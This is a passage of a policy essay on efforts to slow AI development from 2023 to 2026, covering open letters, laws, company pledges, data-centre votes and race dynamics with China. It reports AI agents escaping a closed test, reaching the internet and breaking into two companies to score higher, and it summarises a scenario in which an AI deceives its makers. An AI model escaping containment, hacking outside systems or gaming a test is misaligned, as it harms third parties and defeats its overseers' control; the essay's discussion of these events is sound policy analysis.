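The objection is much stronger against permanent bans than against delay. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models the choice as one between learning by using a technology more and learning by waiting. Using it teaches people about the danger but may be impossible to undo. Waiting means going without the benefits in the meantime, but people can still stop later if the news is bad. On this view, a pause is worthwhile only if people learn something during it. Opponents of geoengineering who block even small experiments give up much of the learning as well as the benefits. Similarly, utilities built so few nuclear reactors after the 1970s that engineers had little chance to find out how to make them cheaper and safer, and their high cost then became another reason not to build them.

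## Artificial intelligence: the warnings and the limits adopted so far

The first large call to pause AI may have come too early, if a pause is worthwhile only when people learn something during it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Harris. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, now wants to slow AI down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he writes that a pause "made little sense back then". The models of 2023 were not capable of much deception or hacking, so in his view studying them would have taught researchers little about how to make later systems safe.

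Amodei is probably right about the research, but governments could have used the time to work out how to inspect laboratories and what to require of them. None of the leading companies paused. That April, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company was not training GPT-5 anyway. Google kept training its Gemini model, and Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, within months of signing. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that such appeals had little success.

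Nobody knows yet how the case of AI will end, but we can compare the warnings with what companies and governments have done so far.

| Date | Event | Force |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter asks for a six-month pause | Call |
| October 2023 | President Biden orders companies to report their largest training runs | Binding until President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* appears | Warning |
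| September 2025 | California adopts a law on the most powerful models | Binding |
| October 2025 | Statement asks for a ban on superintelligence | Call |
| March 2026 | *The AI Doc* opens in American cinemas | Warning |
| June 2026 | Anthropic says the world should have the option of a pause | Call |
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI discloses a break-in by its own agents, which led it to pause training | Company's own choice |
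| 28 July 2026 | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Call |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei proposes a slowdown and promises to admit outside evaluators | Call, with one voluntary commitment |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary |
| 3 November 2026 | American voters restrict data centres | Binding, but only locally |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei outlines a law, and Britain proposes a global pact | Calls |

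### What the early warnings led to

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. A fictional American company uses its AI to speed up its own research, then finds signs that the system is deceiving it. A Chinese rival is only months behind. In one ending, the company carries on and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and a small committee gains enormous power. Harris fears the same two outcomes, chaos and concentrated power.

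The scenario's website had nearly a million visitors within weeks, by its authors' count. In May 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read the scenario and was worried. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then be at the mercy of Chinese AI. Two months later the administration published its AI strategy, titled *Winning the Race*. It would probably have done so whatever Vance had read, but his answer shows that a reader can accept the warning and still see a reason to hurry.

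The October 2025 statement, also from the Future of Life Institute, went further than the 2023 letter. Its signatories wanted a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. They had very different politics, and included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. In a survey that the institute published with the statement, 64% of Americans wanted superhuman AI to be developed only once it was proven safe, or never. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute was campaigning for a ban, which is a reason for some caution about its figures.

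Some critics think warnings like these help the companies they are meant to restrain. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, known for an earlier paper on the faults of language models, replied to the 2023 letter within days. They said the letter spread hype about imaginary digital minds and ignored the workers and artists whom companies were already exploiting. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained that *AI 2027* was fiction and amounted to marketing for companies that want investors to think superhuman AI is near.

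Anthropic later warned investors about the dangers of AI while still expecting to raise money. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus in which the company laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning isn't proof of hype, because companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose serious risks.

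Foresight has produced some binding rules. President Biden's executive order required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said that Biden had grown more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue program is the villain, though his staff were already working on the subject. The order lasted 15 months. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict bill in 2024 and signed a milder one a year later. The milder law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. The European Union's AI Act also requires risk assessments and lets the European Commission order a dangerous model off the market. These rules came before any AI catastrophe, so they are evidence that foresight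 can lead people to regulate a technology. But none of them limits how capable a system may become, or how quickly a company that files its reports may train the next model.

*The AI Doc* is harder to connect with any decision. Its makers interviewed more than 40 people, including three of the five heads of leading AI companies. Ted Tremper, one of the producers, told the Center for Humane Technology that his 78-year-old father, who had never owned a laptop, could explain how AI works after seeing the film. That is slight evidence that the film helps people understand AI, but not that they then act. The July letter came four months after the film, but by then Anthropic had published new warnings and OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies, so the timing alone is little evidence of the film's influence.

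The film's backers also drew hope from two jury verdicts. Center for Humane Technology's *"The AI Doc" Opens Friday* mentions that juries in California and New Mexico found technology companies liable that week for addictive products and for failing to protect children. It presents the verdicts as evidence that people can change the direction of technology. People can do that, but these juries were responding to injuries that children had already suffered rather than to a predicted harm.

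### Before and after the break-in

In 2026 AI companies themselves began asking for a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the change to three disclosures. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June it said that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code and that AI might soon build its own successors without much human oversight. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher.

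The first two disclosures led to warnings and some official action before the break-in became public. In its June report, quoted in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published five days before OpenAI's disclosure, reported that fear of cyberattacks had twice forced the Trump administration into "improvised regulation" that summer, first over Anthropic's newest models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The administration acted even though it publicly opposed such rules and wanted to stay ahead of China. This is the best evidence in the American record that foresight can lead a reluctant government to intervene, although the danger was no longer abstract once a model had demonstrated the skill.

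The attack on Hugging Face seems to have affected Altman more than years of warnings. In February 2023 he wrote that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit growth in the computing power they used. That May he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. OpenAI kept accelerating. After the attack, he called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. Basu also mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacks. If the report is accurate, people inside the company foresaw trouble in time to act on it, but its leaders responded only after the damage.

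A week after the disclosure, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They wanted the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case it became necessary, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI endorsed this cautiously. Its statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said that AI development might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, which a company can agree to without changing anything it is doing now.

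Amodei went further on 12 September, when he wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models and their developers, had found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents took part. Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

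Like Reagan after a Soviet pilot shot down the Korean airliner, Amodei took a real event as a sign of a much larger one that had not happened. Foresight and visible harm are therefore hard, though not impossible, to separate in his decision. Anthropic had already asked for the option of a pause in June, so the break-in did not give it the idea. In September it asked for an immediate slowdown, and this time its rivals agreed. Within nine hours of Amodei's essay, Musk had written "Dario is right", Altman had agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, had called the direction correct.

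Politics may partly explain that sudden agreement. The midterm elections were 51 days away, legislators were asking to stay in session to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The companies may have hoped to prevent harsher rules. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). The sponsors of several state laws had called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all" (New York State Assembly, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). All this pressure drew on the same visible events, so the break-in would still have played an important role if the companies acted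 for political reasons.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

The White House first responded with an accord, which six companies signed on 29 September. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

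Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) lists five elements that a binding law could contain: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the whole industry. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are large, and companies can build it safely.

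The most concrete limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Suppose a company now starts using each new model to develop the next one immediately, and finishes a new generation every six months. If it could do nothing useful during the wait, each generation would take eight or nine months, so progress would slow by a quarter to a third. The actual slowdown would be smaller because people and older models would keep working. Evaluators would gain two or three months with each model before it influenced the next, which would improve safety, but by far less than the signatories of the 2023 letter had in mind.

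OpenAI made a potentially stricter proposal on the same day. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman suggested shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for a global agreement that humans must always control AI, and Hassabis endorsed it. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a sensible place to try because it includes both the United States and China. But so far the compact is an invitation to negotiate, and a government could accept the principle of human control without agreeing on what counts as losing it.

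David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company is using regulation to shut out smaller ones. He argued that big laboratories can afford the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but the many small firms that customise models cannot. The political scientist Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants regulation but does not think the head of Anthropic should decide how the industry slows down, because the company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

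Both are right that Anthropic has an interest. A leader that slows everyone equally keeps its lead, and in the race model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader also has more reason to pause. But that interest doesn't show that the fear is false. Congress could exempt small firms by applying the rules only to the most capable systems, though VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, which users can download and strip of their safeguards. Amodei has also taken some positions that are unlikely for a company seeking protection. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that complying with the new rules should not protect companies from being sued.

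In September, Berkowitz reports, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down before any law required it. If they did not, he wrote, their call would be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick. Since then Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, pushed back its releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. These steps are modest, but they are about as much as a company can do alone if it believes its rivals will use the time to catch up. An honest company in this prisoner's dilemma would therefore fail Sacks's test, just as a cynical one would.

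### Data centres and the lack of one obvious disaster

On 3 November, American voters adopted binding limits on data centres. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), on the site Political Wire, cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states. Voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained mainly about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

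These votes restrain something that AI companies need, but they give little support to Harris's claim. The voters only had to imagine a higher bill, not the end of human control. Many were voting on centres that nobody had built yet, so they too used foresight, but they foresaw a familiar harm that they could see in neighbouring towns. They also faced no dilemma, because a town that turns away a data centre keeps its water whatever other towns do. The company can usually build somewhere else. Trump backed more data centres on the day he presented the safety accord (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026).

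The votes also illustrate Daniel Kwan's worry that AI, unlike nuclear war, has no single worst case to show on screen. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode about *The AI Doc*, Harris listed a data centre on old farmland, a niece who cannot find a job and a model that rewrites its own code, and said these have little in common. Jonathan Wang, another producer, said his fear for the environment had led him to the subject, and he thought any starting point was as good as another.

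Wang may be right about how to build a movement, but not about how to choose a limit. A voter who worries about her water supply would be satisfied if the company built its data centre in a desert and recycled the cooling water, but that would not reassure someone who fears superintelligence. The two can vote together against one data centre and then disagree about nearly every other rule. Among AI developers, the attack on Hugging Face has come closest to providing a shared picture of the danger, and Amodei asked every leading company to act as if it had happened to them. Most other people find the image of a swarm of programs trying to cheat on a test much less frightening than that of a mushroom cloud.

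### Fear as a reason to build

Some of the people who took the warnings most seriously founded the companies that are now racing to build AI. In May 2015, Altman told Musk in an email, later released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. He suggested that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning that AI could kill everyone, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (AGI is AI with the full range of human abilities). He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get early funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. When Musk presented xAI that July, four months after the pause letter, he said he would pause AI if he could, but he thought a pause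 was unrealistic and so would build his own.

Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, hoping to show that a careful company could succeed and that others would copy its methods. He calls this a "race to the top" but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz argues that the strategy leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that this does more harm than good if even Anthropic's safety is not good enough.

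These men had other reasons too. Building AI has made most of them rich and all of them famous, and fear is a more flattering motive to claim than ambition. Google and others would have kept developing AI without them, though perhaps more slowly. Still, Altman's email was private, and he wrote it before there was a company to defend. Like Szilard in 1939, he wanted to build a technology he feared before a rival did.

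Fear of China now also discourages both governments and companies from slowing down. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that Chinese projects would pull ahead. This limits his own plan. If the United States were nine months ahead, each wait set it back the full 60 to 90 days, and China did not slow down, the lead would be gone within three to five generations of models. He wants to extend the lead by restricting chip exports. Chinese officials may see those restrictions as proof that America is racing, and hurry in response. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, compared the situation to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could make governments tolerate catastrophic risks.

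### How far the five steps have been met

Most of the people leading AI development now say they believe it is dangerous, and more than a thousand of their employees have signed statements to that effect. Belief is much weaker among those who could compel them to stop. In September, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears. Some outside experts also doubt that the companies mean what they say. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think the June call was genuine. He put the chance of a slowdown at zero because "Elon Musk would never slow down". Musk endorsed a slowdown three months later, though that doesn't show he would carry one out.

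Some people at the AI companies are willing to act, but this has led to delays of weeks rather than years. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Altman postponed OpenAI's public share offering so that the company could make safety decisions more freely. Yet on the day of the White House accord, OpenAI launched a range of products designed to make AI act more independently, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

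Common knowledge has advanced the most. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have known of one another's fears since all three signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, but none could be sure that the others were ready to slow down. Since 12 September all three, and Musk, have publicly backed a slowdown, and each knows that the others heard. Harris predicted that this common knowledge would lead to agreement. In a sense it has, because the companies now agree that someone should slow them all down, but they have not agreed on what "slow" means. Public statements also don't guarantee action. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, players announced their pledges too, and most broke them when the location of the danger was uncertain. Nor does the common knowledge extend to China, where Berkowitz saw no sign of a similar change of mind.

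By the developers' own account, holding back is not yet the best choice for each of them. The signatories of the July letter said that no laboratory could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". If each would hold back once sure that the others would too, a law could give them that assurance, which is why Amodei wants one. He also expects some kinds of agreement between companies to be "legally challenging", so they may need the government's permission to coordinate. This leaves the decision with Congress. Lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI by mid-September, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, expected no quick path. By late October, many in Washington regarded the industry's leaders as a "monumental political liability", according to Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026). Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate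 AI* (2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the November plan. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and "no real enforcement". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that members of both parties drafted a bill in June that would even override state AI laws for three years.

The developers therefore have no binding agreement with one another. Some ways to verify one are starting to appear. Evaluators with the same access as employees could see whether a company was training a model it had promised to delay, much as bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. The United States and China have also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help them manage an accident but does not limit what either may build. A treaty between them would need inspectors in both Chinese and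 American laboratories, and Amodei proposes only that democratic governments attempt such coordination "to the extent this is possible".
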